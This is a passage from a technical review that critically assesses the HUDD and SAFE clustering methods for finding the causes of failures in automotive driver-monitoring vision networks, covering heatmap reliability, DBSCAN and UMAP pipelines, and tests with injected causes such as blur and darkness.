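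The eye-closure clusters are weaker, with only 29% reaching the 90% threshold. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that these failures form irregularly shaped groups, which Ward linkage cannot capture because it favours compact, rounded clusters. The images in some eye-closure clusters also share features that the simulator has no setting for, such as narrow, almond-shaped eyes, so the test cannot detect them.

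Images that fail together may share a setting that didn't cause the failures, so Fahmy and colleagues also checked whether the shared setting was a plausible cause. They listed values at which they expected failures. For gaze, these included the borders between classes, a head turned fully to one side and an abnormally open eye. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings had a variance reduction of at least 50% and an average close to a listed value. In total, 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 eye-closure clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters passed.

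For gaze, the paper lists 16 clusters in one table but tests only 15, and it doesn't explain the difference. Fahmy's thesis repeats both numbers. If the sixteenth cluster existed and failed the test, the pass rate would be 81% instead of 87%.

A larger problem is that the test defines "close" too generously. Most settings pass if the average lies within a quarter of the interval between two neighbouring listed values. The gaze borders are 45 degrees apart, so any average within 11.25 degrees of a border passes, which covers half of all possible angles. A cluster of very similar gaze angles would therefore pass half the time even if its average fell at random. Head pose has two angles with listed values, including 0 degrees, which means the head faces straight ahead. If both angles vary little within a cluster and their averages are independent, the cluster has a 75% chance of passing at random.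 At that rate, 15 or more of 17 clusters would pass about one time in six.

The head-pose result is therefore weak evidence that HUDD finds causes. The gaze result is somewhat stronger, although those clusters could also pass on settings other than the angle. Neither test uses the images the network handled correctly, so neither can show that a condition raises the failure rate.

### Did HUDD find every cause?

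According to the paper's abstract, HUDD identified "all the distinct root causes" of the failures, and Fahmy and colleagues repeat this in the paper on the tool. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The researchers did find a plausible explanation for every cluster, partly by looking at the ones that had failed the test. Of the two gaze clusters that failed, one showed abnormally open eyes and the other showed pupils partly covered by the eyelid. But the researchers couldn't check whether the clusters covered every cause, because nobody had a list of the true causes for these networks.

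Attaoui and colleagues came closer to the right test when they evaluated SAFE, the group's next method. They counted how many of the listed values had at least one matching HUDD cluster. In the runs they show in detail, HUDD covered 10 of 14 values for gaze, 7 of 14 for eye closure and 6 of 10 for head pose.

One of the gaze values HUDD missed was a head turned to 220 degrees, at one end of the simulator's range. Heads turned that far were the original paper's example of a rare condition that good average accuracy could hide. HUDD did cover the other end, 160 degrees. It also missed heads tilted fully up or down, and for head pose it missed three of the four extreme angles. Part of the face is hardest to see in these positions.

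These counts only approximate how many causes HUDD missed, because the researchers listed values where they expected failures. Six of the seven values missing for eye closure are borders between gaze directions, which have little to do with whether an eye is open. A network may also handle a listed value well, leaving no failures there to group. That seems unlikely for gaze, because SAFE found clusters at all four values that HUDD missed, though perhaps in a differently trained copy of the network. The gaze result therefore counts against the claim that HUDD found every cause. The group later injected known causes, such as blur and darkness, which let them check such claims more directly.

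### A cause that every failure shares

HUDD's head-pose results raise a problem that better clustering would not solve. The network learned from six simulated faces, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 44% on a seventh. Fahmy and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar face and the difficulty of the task, but nearly all of HUDD's 17 clusters point to head angles.

Clustering separates images by their differences, but all 1,580 failing images show the same face. If the unfamiliar face changed every heatmap in the same way, the change would cancel out when HUDD subtracted one heatmap from another. The variance-reduction test could not detect the face's effect either, because a setting that is the same in every failing image has zero variance, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Fahmy and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from how the method works.

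The network had learned the same nine poses well on the six training faces, so a turned head may be difficult only when the face is new. If so, the errors occur at certain head angles, but the unfamiliar face causes them. An engineer who had only the clusters might conclude that the angles themselves are the problem and order more images of them.

The effects of a new face can still appear in the clusters if they vary between images. Two of the head-pose clusters contain faces with visible white teeth, which Fahmy and colleagues did not find in the training images. The teeth can form a cluster because they show in only some of the test images, while the face itself is in all of them. An engineer who noticed the teeth might suspect that the new face contributed to the failures.

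Retraining gives some support to this explanation. The researchers expanded the training data by about 4%, adding just under 700 images, including repeats, of two further faces. The retrained network's accuracy rose by 22 percentage points to about 66%, even though they picked the images without using the clusters. This doesn't prove that the variety of faces made the difference, because no comparison network received the same number of extra images of the original six faces.

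The correctly handled images also show the seventh face, so looking at them would not have revealed the cause either. Finding it requires a comparison with images of other people. In this case, the gap between training and test accuracy was a clear enough warning before clustering began. A slightly misfocused camera would be harder to notice if it had taken every image in both the training and test sets.

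### How far the heatmaps can be trusted

HUDD assumes that its heatmaps reflect how the network reached its output. Several studies give reasons to doubt this for the LRP rule that HUDD uses for linear layers, which counts only positive weights. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) argues that as this rule passes relevance back through many layers, the result depends less and less on which output the relevance started from.

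An example with two neurons per layer, A and B, shows the effect. Suppose that, at each step back, A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the previous layer and 30% to B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. After one step, the split between A and B is 70 to 30 if all the relevance started at A, and 40 to 60 if it started at B. After three steps, the splits are about 58 to 42 and 56 to 44. In a real network the percentages depend on the image, but for any one image the starting class matters less with each layer.

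If this happens in HUDD, heatmaps from layers far from the output would mainly show what is in the image and little about why the network chose the wrong class. HUDD would then group images that look alike, whether or not the network failed on them for the same reason. The effect is probably smaller in AlexNet than in the much deeper ResNet-50, one of the networks in which *When Explanations Lie* observed it. It is probably smaller still in the layers close to AlexNet's output.

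*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains why heatmaps of this type can look convincing yet change little when random weights replace the network's learned ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises against basing strong claims about a network's reasoning on such heatmaps alone.

An engineer could run a simple version of this check on HUDD by randomising the network's weights, recomputing the heatmaps for the same failing images and clustering them again. If most of the clusters stayed the same, they would reflect the images more than anything the network had learned. Fahmy and colleagues did not include such a check in their evaluation.

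The same LRP rule can also assign different relevance to networks that produce the same outputs, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows on VGG19, a convolutional network. When the researchers rearranged part of the network without changing any of its outputs, the rule assigned almost all the relevance to parts of the image that had no connection to the output under study. HUDD could therefore produce different clusters for two versions of a gaze network that make identical mistakes.

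Other results favour LRP. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested several methods on ResNet-18 by removing the pixels that each ranked highest. LRP and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, caused the steepest initial drop in the network's confidence, and the researchers judged these two to have the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of such tests depend on the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them. These tests also score pixel heatmaps one image at a time, while HUDD depends on the differences between heatmaps of inner layers.

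A more basic problem, which Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLRP*, is that classic LRP cannot run at all on the vision transformers they consider. Fahmy and colleagues had written in 2020 that LRP works with any network design. A vision transformer is a newer design that divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Published extensions such as AttnLRP work for the original vision transformer, but they lack rules for the steps by which later designs merge patches or limit their influence to small windows.

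When the researchers extended AttnLRP to five of these later networks anyway, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, so looking at them would not have revealed the problem. HUDD's choice of layer would be vulnerable to both faults. If every heatmap contained only zeros, the rescaling would divide zero by zero and at least cause an error. But a few greatly inflated scores would shrink all the other distances and make the damaged layer look like the best one.

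The evidence for LRP on the original transformer design is mixed. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) hid 196 patches one at a time and scored each method by how much more damage came from hiding the patches it ranked as important than from hiding those it ranked as unimportant. On ImageNet photographs, a form of LRP scored 0.340, compared with 0.269 for the weakest method and 0.382 for the researchers' own. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that earlier versions of LRP leave out the relevance of positional encodings, the numbers that represent each patch's position. That omission could matter a great deal for a network that locates face landmarks, since its task is mostly to find positions.

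Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues propose HiLRP to restore the missing relevance, and they report that it works on all the transformer families they tested except some hybrids with convolutional layers. None of the transformer studies has tried clustering a car network's failures with the corrected heatmaps. An engineer who wants to use HUDD on a transformer can first do a simple check by adding up the relevance at each layer and comparing the total with the output score.

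## SAFE, which groups failures by how the images look

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a carmaker may not have. Someone also has to supply a relevance rule for each type of layer. Attaoui, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand therefore developed SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which they describe in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*. SAFE needs only the failing images and groups them by how a different network represents them.

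The researchers also had doubts about HUDD's distance. It takes a lot of computation, and if only a few neurons matter for a failure, small differences in all the others can outweigh the differences in those few. Suppose that 100 of the 43,264 neurons in AlexNet's eighth layer matter and differ by 0.5 between two images, while the rest differ by 0.03. The 100 neurons add 25 to the squared distance and the others add about 39, so most of it comes from neurons that are irrelevant to the failure.

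### From an image to 256 numbers

SAFE shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels and runs it through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It uses the numbers from a late layer as the image's feature vector and ignores the predicted class. This form of transfer learning can work on eyes and heads because a network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object responds to edges, corners and shapes that occur in many other images. The researchers preferred VGG-16 because it gives 512 features, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 for most of the alternatives, and runs faster than the deeper VGG-19.

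Many features are correlated, so SAFE compresses them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first finds the direction in which the images' feature vectors x vary most, which is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w·x. Each later direction maximises this variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

For example, four images might have the feature pairs (1, 2), (2, 1), (5, 6) and (6, 5). Along w = (1, 1)/√2, they lie at −2.83, −2.83, 2.83 and 2.83 from their average, which gives a variance of 8. The variance along the other diagonal is only 0.5. Keeping just the first component, the position along w, halves the number of features and preserves 94% of the variance. The centers of the first two and last two images stay as far apart as before, but the images within each group now have the same feature value.

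That would be a mistake if the failure depended on the small difference within each pair, because PCA ranks directions by variance without using any information about the failure. SAFE keeps 256 components, so it probably loses little. The researchers tried powers of two from 2 to 256, and 256 gave the best clusters by the silhouette index. Since 256 was the largest number they tried, a larger one might have done better.

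The group's papers give different numbers of features. The original paper reduces 512 features to 256, while *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), a paper on the software, starts from 4,096. Attaoui and colleagues' study of 99 pipelines reduces 2,048 to 100. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to check the code to see which layer supplies the features.

### Grouping by density

SAFE clusters the compressed vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions, where points lie close together. Its two settings are a radius ε and a minimum number of points, MinPts. A core point has at least MinPts points within ε, counting itself. A border point has fewer but lies within ε of a core point, and every other point is noise.

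Here are eight points with ε = 1 and MinPts = 3:

| Point | Position | Points within ε | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | A, B | Border |
| B | (2, 1) | A, B, C | Core |
| C | (3, 1) | B, C, D | Core |
| D | (3, 2) | C, D, E | Core |
| E | (3, 3) | D, E | Border |
| F | (8, 8) | F, G | Noise |
| G | (8, 9) | F, G | Noise |
| H | (6, 2) | H | Noise |

DBSCAN links core points that lie within ε of each other and then attaches the border points. The result is one L-shaped cluster containing points A to E. HUDD's Ward linkage might break up a longer version of this L. The drawback of linking points in a chain is that the ends may have little in common. Here, A and E are 2.83 apart, almost as far as H is from the cluster.

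To choose ε, SAFE measures each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the place where they start to rise sharply. Here seven of the distances are 1 and the last is 3, so ε is 1. SAFE then runs DBSCAN with several values of MinPts and keeps the result with the highest silhouette index. For one image the index is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. This is an odd choice for a method meant to find irregular shapes, because a long or curved cluster has a large a and scores worse than a compact one.

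With MinPts = 2, F and G would form a second cluster. With MinPts = 4, no image would be a core point, so all eight would be noise. In a worked example with 1,580 head-pose failures, SAFE selected ε = 0.9 and MinPts = 9 and produced 20 clusters.

### Failures left out as noise

SAFE leaves noise images out of the clusters it shows the engineer. If MinPts is 9 and only eight failures involve sunglasses, those images cannot form a cluster of their own. The engineer could go through every cluster without learning that sunglasses are a problem.

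Attaoui and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, since MinPts will seldom exceed 10. In their example, ten images of eyes in an unusual position form a cluster as long as MinPts is 10 or less. But the images must also lie close together, so ten images of drivers in sunglasses, each with the head at a different angle, could all be classed as noise.

The researchers do not say how many failures SAFE discarded, but their count of core points sets an upper limit. In a typical run, 88% of the gaze failures and 90% of the eye-closure failures were core points, so SAFE could have discarded at most about a tenth of either set as noise. Core points made up 40% of the face-landmark failures and only 22% of the head-pose failures, so up to about 1,200 of the roughly 1,500 head-pose failures in a typical run could be missing from the clusters.

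HUDD assigns every failure to a cluster, but a rare cause can go unnoticed in a large one. SAFE's noise is easier to deal with because the software writes each image's cluster label to a file, which an engineer can use to find the unclustered images. The engineer could then look through a sample of them or cluster them again with a smaller MinPts. Until someone does this, these failures have no proposed cause, and a safety analysis should report how many there are.

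### SAFE compared with HUDD

The researchers tested SAFE on the same six networks as HUDD. They trained five of these networks ten times each, on different splits of the data, and ran SAFE after each training. The table gives medians, and also the range for the number of clusters. The last two columns show the share of clusters in which the variance of at least one simulator setting fell by 90% or more.

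| Network | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters | HUDD, variance cut by 90% | SAFE, variance cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 (14–31) | 93% | 100% |
| Eye closure | 14 | 26 (21–33) | 29% | 100% |
| Head pose | 17 | 24 (20–30) | 82% | 90% |
| Face landmarks | 71 | 64 (one run) | 85% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses (photographs) | 14 | 2 (always 2) | – | – |
| Traffic signs (photographs) | 20 | 9 (7–12) | – | – |

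The researchers treat having fewer clusters as an advantage because it leaves fewer images to inspect, but this advantage seems doubtful for eyeglasses. With two clusters for about 820 failures, an engineer inspecting five images per cluster would look at only ten images and might learn very little from them. The network decides whether a person wears glasses, so it can either miss glasses or report glasses that are not there. If the clusters merely separate people with glasses from people without, the engineer could have sorted the failures that way without clustering.

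The eye-closure result is by far the largest improvement. On head pose, SAFE does better than HUDD at the 90% threshold but worse at 80%. All of HUDD's clusters reached the 80% threshold, compared with a median of 92% of SAFE's. The researchers call the difference at 80% insignificant, but they tested only whether SAFE was better, and the p-value of 0.99 means that HUDD, if anything, did better in these runs. They also ran HUDD only once per network because it is demanding to run, so nobody knows how much its results would have varied.

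The next check measures the percentage of clusters whose shared setting is close to a value at which the researchers expected failures. "Close" is defined as loosely here as it was for HUDD alone. SAFE and HUDD tied on gaze, at about 86%. SAFE scored 100% on eye closure and 90% on head pose, while HUDD scored 57% and 88%.

SAFE's clusters also covered more of the listed values: a median of 92% for gaze, 64% for eye closure and 80% for head pose, compared with 71%, 50% and 60% for HUDD. Having more clusters raises coverage even by chance. If each cluster's average gaze angle fell at random, 16 clusters would cover about 64% of the borders between gaze classes, and 25 would cover about 80%. But in the run shown in detail, HUDD had already covered all eight borders, so SAFE's gain on gaze did not come from covering more of them. The four values that only SAFE covered were mostly extreme head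 positions.

SAFE also takes much less time and space than HUDD. For gaze, SAFE's features occupied 74 megabytes and HUDD's heatmaps 78,641. Extracting the features took 176 seconds, while computing the heatmaps took 3,920. These times exclude the later steps, which the researchers say took only seconds. But elsewhere they say they could not repeat HUDD ten times because its distance matrices took so long, so the real gap in time is probably larger.

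### Whether smaller clusters explain the gain

SAFE divided the eye-closure failures into clusters of at most 19 images on average, about half the size of HUDD's. Smaller clusters tend to contain more similar images, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

The effect can be large near a threshold. Suppose the failures are spread evenly over the range of one setting. Dividing the range into three equal parts reduces the variance within each part by 89%, so no cluster reaches the 90% threshold. With four equal parts, the reduction is 94% and every cluster reaches the threshold, although the fourth cluster adds no insight into why the network fails.

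The researchers also credit SAFE's ability to find irregularly shaped clusters. Because 90% of the images are core points, they infer that the eye-closure clusters have complex shapes. But a high share of core points shows that the images are densely packed, whatever the shape of the cluster. For example, ten images in a small round ball, all within ε of one another, are all core points when MinPts is 9.

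The best evidence that cluster size isn't the whole explanation comes from face landmarks, where SAFE did slightly better than HUDD with fewer clusters. But SAFE may have had an advantage there because it could leave out badly fitting failures as noise, while HUDD had to put all 1,554 into clusters. Removing the outlying images from HUDD's clusters would probably have made them more uniform too.

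The researchers could easily have run a fairer comparison by leaving out the images that SAFE had labelled as noise and stopping HUDD at 26 clusters for eye closure, since agglomerative clustering passes through every possible number of clusters as it merges them. Any remaining difference would have come from the features or the clustering algorithm.

SAFE replaced both HUDD's heatmaps and its Ward linkage, so comparing the two methods doesn't show how much each change mattered. Attaoui and colleagues later clustered heatmaps with DBSCAN, compressing the data with UMAP instead of PCA. On the networks' own failures, this combination reached 92% purity, against 87% for VGG-16 features treated the same way, but it covered 91% of the suspected causes instead of 100%. At least part of HUDD's disadvantage therefore seems to have come from Ward linkage rather than the heatmaps.

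### Two kinds of similarity

The two methods group images differently because HUDD relies on what the failing network used, while SAFE relies on the features VGG-16 extracts. HUDD's approach is attractive because the analysis is meant to explain why this particular network fails. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a network that labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set had a severe gender imbalance. Heatmaps of the failures could highlight long hair. SAFE might instead group the same pictures by hospital background or camera distance, which would spread the long-haired doctors over several clusters. SAFE's own results hint at this problem, since about 10% of its clusters differ from others only in a setting that the researchers had not listed as a likely cause of failure.

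The main argument for SAFE is that engineers have to recognise the cause of a failure by looking at the images, so a cluster based on neuron relevance is of little use if its images have nothing visible in common. Heatmaps can also separate failures that share a cause when that cause affects the whole image. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes. Their heatmaps may differ although blur is the problem in both. HUDD's advantage also depends on heatmaps that reflect the network's reasoning, and the tests of LRP give some reason to doubt that they do.

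SAFE similarly depends on VGG-16, because it can only group images by conditions that affect VGG-16's features. Attaoui and colleagues expect this to work for cars because they say VGG-16 learned classes that include cars, faces and eyes. The standard 1,000 ImageNet classes include several kinds of car, but none for faces or eyes. The gaze results are better evidence, since they show that the features can separate images of eyes by at least some simulator settings.

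The network under study affects SAFE's clusters only by determining which images fail. If two gaze networks failed on exactly the same images, one because of reflections in the driver's glasses and the other because the frames hid the eyelids, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both. The clusters alone therefore show only that some of the failing images have similar VGG-16 features.

An engineer can check whether the network also fails unusually often on such images by extracting features from the correctly handled images and counting how many fall within ε of a cluster's core points. If a cluster of 200 gaze failures has 50 such neighbours, the network fails on 80% of the images in that region. If it has 4,800, the failure rate is 4%, the same as in the whole test set.

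## The test of 99 clustering pipelines on injected causes

Nobody knows the true causes of the failures that HUDD and SAFE group, so comparisons between the two methods relied on simulator settings and on values at which the researchers expected failures. Inspecting the images doesn't reliably identify the causes either, because two engineers may disagree about whether a cabin is too dark. Attaoui and colleagues therefore created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly, altered them in known ways so that it failed, and tested whether 99 clustering pipelines could group the altered images by type of alteration.

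The network succeeded on the original of every altered image, so the researchers know that removing the condition removes these failures. Neither HUDD nor SAFE can establish this for a natural cluster.

### Nine ways to make an image fail

The researchers used six networks. Four process simulated images of the cabin, and two process real road images from a dashboard camera.

| Network | Injected causes | Images per cause |
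|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling | 80 |
| Eye closure | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling | 20 |
| Head pose | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling, hand, mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses | 90 |
| Rear seat | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling, unfamiliar object | 30 |
| Steering angle (road) | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling | 90 |
| Car position (road) | Noise, blur, darkness, scaling | 90 |

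Noise randomly changes the pixels to imitate a defective camera. Blur, with a radius of 30 pixels, imitates camera shake. Darkness multiplies the brightness by 0.3. Scaling shrinks the picture and surrounds it with black to imitate a misconfigured camera. For the head-pose network, the researchers placed a hand over part of the face or drew a white mask, sunglasses or clear glasses on it. The rear-seat network has to distinguish empty seats, unaccompanied children and adults. Its unfamiliar objects, such as a washing machine or a handbag, did not appear in its training data.

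For the four classification networks, the researchers altered ten images of each class for every cause. The eight gaze classes gave 80 blurred eye images, 80 dark ones and so on. They also added an equal-sized group of the network's own failures, because an engineer would normally find these in the data too.

### What goes into a pipeline

A pipeline consists of a source of features, an optional step that compresses them, and a clustering algorithm. The study had 11 sources of features, three options for compression (including none) and three algorithms, which makes 99 pipelines.

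Eight of the 11 sources came from four networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception. The researchers used each network both as it was and after fine-tuning, which trained its later layers further on images from the car network's task. The ninth source was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The last two were heatmaps, one of the input pixels and one of the inner layer that HUDD selects.

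K-means, the simplest of the three algorithms, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats the last two steps. DBSCAN, which SAFE uses, finds dense regions by using a fixed radius to measure density. HDBSCAN varies that radius and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of values.

The 99 pipelines don't include the original HUDD because it uses agglomerative clustering, which the researchers dropped after it scored poorly in a preliminary trial. The pipeline closest to SAFE uses PCA to reduce the features to 10 components, while the group's papers report 100 or 256 for SAFE itself.

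UMAP, the other compression method, turns each image's features into a point on a two-dimensional map. It first links each image to its nearest neighbours, then moves the points until linked images lie close together. It sets what counts as "near" separately for each image, based on the distances to that image's neighbours.

Attaoui and colleagues list UMAP's failure to preserve density as its main limitation, but it may help DBSCAN, which has to use one radius everywhere. Suppose that neighbouring images are 1 apart within both the dark group and the noisy group, and that the gap between the two groups is 3. Images with a hand over the face vary more, so their neighbours are 5 apart. DBSCAN needs a radius below 3 to separate the dark images from the noisy ones, but it then discards the hand images as outliers. Keeping the hand images takes a radius of 5, which merges the other two groups.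 On UMAP's map, all three groups may be about equally tight, and one radius can then work for all of them.

### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that belong to its most common injected cause:

purity = (images with the most common injected cause) / (all images in the cluster).

Attaoui and colleagues count a cause as covered when it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. If 18 of a cluster's 20 images are blurred, its purity is 0.90 and it covers blur. With 17 blurred images, its purity would be 0.85 and it would cover no cause. A network's coverage is the share of its injected causes that are covered.

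The average purity gives every cluster the same weight, so a pure cluster of two images counts as much as a mixed one of 70. A pure cluster of two blurred images is enough to cover blur, even if the other 78 blurred images are scattered or discarded as noise points. Both measures therefore show whether an engineer could find a cause somewhere among the clusters, but not how many of its failures the clusters capture.

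### Which pipelines worked

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the combination of VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, which reached an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes. The table compares its averages over the six networks with those of some of the alternatives.

| Features | Compression | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
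| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | DBSCAN | 87.5% | 65.8% |
| VGG-16 (closest to SAFE) | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Pixel heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| Autoencoder | UMAP | DBSCAN | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |

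VGG-16 is not clearly better than its closest alternatives. Of the 29 combinations of network and cause, VGG-16 covered 28, Inception-V3 covered 29 and ResNet-50 covered 27. A difference of one combination means little, because UMAP involves random steps and the paper doesn't report how much these numbers would vary if the pipelines were run again.

The choice of UMAP with DBSCAN has a much larger effect. Averaging the published coverage over the four ImageNet networks without fine-tuning gives:

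| Compression | K-means | DBSCAN | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 42% | 66% |
| PCA | 42% | 46% | 37% |
| UMAP | 73% | 95% | 42% |

Neither UMAP nor DBSCAN is enough alone. DBSCAN does worse than K-means on uncompressed features, and UMAP makes HDBSCAN worse. Attaoui and colleagues attribute UMAP's success to the compact, well-separated groups it produces, but that would not explain why HDBSCAN fails on the same compressed features.

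The recommended pipeline was weakest on the rear-seat network, where its purity was 79.7% and it covered four of the five causes (80%). Xception covered only two. The rear-seat network is the only one with unfamiliar objects, which are probably harder to group than blurred images because objects such as a washing machine and a handbag don't look alike, and most of the picture around them stays the same. However, the paper does not report which cause the recommended pipeline missed.

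### The number of clusters

The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters to find 28 causes, or about six per cause. Head pose alone had 77 clusters for eight causes. Across all the experiments, three-quarters of this pipeline's clusters contained at most 13 images.

Attaoui and colleagues estimate that the clusters save 91% of the inspection work, because an engineer would inspect 174 clusters instead of 1,990 altered images. They assume that inspecting a whole cluster, shown as an animation, takes no more work than inspecting a single image. If the engineer instead looked at five images from each cluster, that would mean inspecting up to 870 images, and the saving would fall to about 56%. The count of 174 also leaves out the clusters that contain only the network's own failures, which the engineer would have to inspect as well.

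K-means produced far fewer clusters, but its coverage is unclear because two of the paper's tables disagree. With uncompressed VGG-16 features, it covers 17 of the 29 causes in one table, while the percentages in the other work out to 23. If the paper's cluster counts are right, 23 is too high, because it includes four causes for the steering network, which has only two clusters, and a cluster can cover only one cause.

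Redundant clusters are a problem for anyone who treats the number of clusters as the number of faults, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do with clusters that HDBSCAN builds from compressed VGG-16 features. Their pipeline differs from the one that gave 174 clusters. However, the HDBSCAN pipeline with the highest coverage in the 99-pipeline study, which used uncompressed ResNet-50 features, produced 284 clusters for the 29 injected causes, so counting its clusters would have overestimated the number of causes almost tenfold.

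### Why fine-tuning and heatmaps did worse

Fine-tuning an extractor does not necessarily help it reveal the causes of failures, even though training on eyes should help it represent eyes. Attaoui and colleagues fine-tuned the extractors on unaltered images, arguing that engineers could not have included causes they had not foreseen. This taught the extractors to distinguish the task's classes, but the researchers suggest that the extractors also lost features that could have revealed the alterations.

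The gaze results fit this explanation well. Each injected cause has ten images of every gaze class, so a pipeline that sorted the images perfectly by class would put equal numbers of dark, blurred, noisy and scaled images in each cluster. With the network's own failures mixed in, purity would be about 20%. K-means reached 26% purity with features from the fine-tuned VGG-16, compared with 92% with features from VGG-16 without fine-tuning.

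The researchers attribute the heatmaps' poor results to causes that affect every pixel, as in the earlier example of the two blurred faces. This may contribute to the low purity, but it can't fully explain it, because HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN covered all four causes for gaze and all four for car position, and all of these causes affect the whole image.

It is also unclear how much worse the heatmaps are than VGG-16. In the paper's full results for the three networks that handle gaze, eye closure and head pose, HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN have an average purity of 66% and a coverage of 75%. In a summary table of what should be the same test, the figures are 99% and 96%, which would put the heatmaps almost level with VGG-16. The paper doesn't explain the difference. VGG-16 still seems the safer choice, because in the summary table its coverage is 93% when the causes occur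 in unequal numbers, against 68% for the heatmaps.

### Rare causes

In the tests so far, every cause for a given network had the same number of images. Attaoui and colleagues then drew ten new sets of failures for each network, in which the number of images per cause varied at random. This gave 290 causes, counting each set separately. They called a cause infrequent if its share of the failing images was below the median of 18%.

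| Pipeline | Coverage, frequent | Coverage, infrequent | Purity, frequent | Purity, infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% | 100% | 94% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 73% | 99% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% | 100% | 87% |
| VGG-16, no compression, K-means | 86% | 51% | 96% | 76% |

Even the best pipeline missed about one in seven of the infrequent causes. When a cause has few images, DBSCAN may discard them as noise or attach them to the edge of another cluster. K-means does worse because it tends to produce clusters of similar size.

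The 18% threshold below which a cause counts as "infrequent" is also high. In a gaze set with four injected causes and the network's own failures, an equal share would be 20%. In a head-pose set, which has nine groups, an equal share would be about 11%, so a cause with 63 of the 405 images (about 16%) counts as infrequent despite being larger than average. The drop from 100% to 85% therefore reflects ordinary causes as well as rare ones.

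Results for narrower ranges are more informative. Between 5% and 20%, only the recommended pipeline covered more than 90% of the causes on average. Between 5% and 10%, the researchers report that it covered 90%, but they give its purity only as above 70%. They write that no pipeline does well below 5%. Roughly one in eight of the 290 causes was that rare, based on the published sizes of the sets.

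According to the paper's abstract, the results hold even for causes seen in a small percentage of the failing images. This is roughly true of coverage for causes with a share of 5% to 10%, but it is wrong below 5%, where safety engineers most need help. In the earlier example, sunglasses appeared in ten of 5,371 gaze failures, or about 0.2%. The rarest cause in these experiments was image scaling, which accounted for two of 290 steering failures, or 0.7%. The study therefore gives no good reason to assume that the pipeline would find the sunglasses.

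### The networks' own failures

Attaoui and colleagues also ran the pipelines on failures they had not injected. They could do this only for the gaze, eye-closure and head-pose networks, for which they knew the simulator settings behind each image. If a setting was close to a suspected trouble spot, such as the border between two gaze classes, they treated it as the cause of the failure. The recommended pipeline covered 100% of these suspected causes with a purity of 87%.

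This 100% is not comparable with the 96.7% for injected causes, because the researchers changed the definition of coverage. A cluster now covers the suspected cause most common among its images, even if that cause accounts for less than 90% of them. For example, if eight of a cluster's 20 images lie near one gaze border and fewer share any other cause, the cluster covers that border.

The researchers also left out every failure with no suspected cause. They kept 4,937 of the 5,371 gaze failures, but only 865 of the 1,580 head-pose failures and 283 of the 506 eye-closure failures. An engineer using the method on a new network could not remove the unexplained failures first, and these failures might make the clusters less distinct.

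The eye-closure test is especially weak. Of its 283 images, 279 have the same suspected cause, an unrealistic pupil position, so almost any way of grouping them would give a purity of about 99%. If the recommended pipeline scored 99% here, its average on the other two networks would be about 81%. The second suspected cause, an eye near the border between open and closed, applies to 192 images, nearly all of which also have the first. The second cause can be strictly more common in a cluster only if the cluster contains at least one of the four images that lack the first, so the 100% coverage depends either on those four images or on how the researchers broke ties.

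Head pose provides better evidence. One suspected cause, an extreme head angle, accounted for only six of 865 images, yet the pipeline still produced a cluster in which it was the most common cause. Extreme poses probably look different enough from the rest to form a small group of their own.

Fine-tuned extractors had much higher coverage here than on injected failures. With UMAP and DBSCAN, they covered between 77% and 95% of the suspected causes, though their purity was only 52% to 55%. The higher coverage supports the explanation that fine-tuning preserves the features of the original task and loses the others. K-means usually covered about half of the suspected causes, so UMAP with DBSCAN is the best choice on this test too.

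### How far injected causes resemble natural ones

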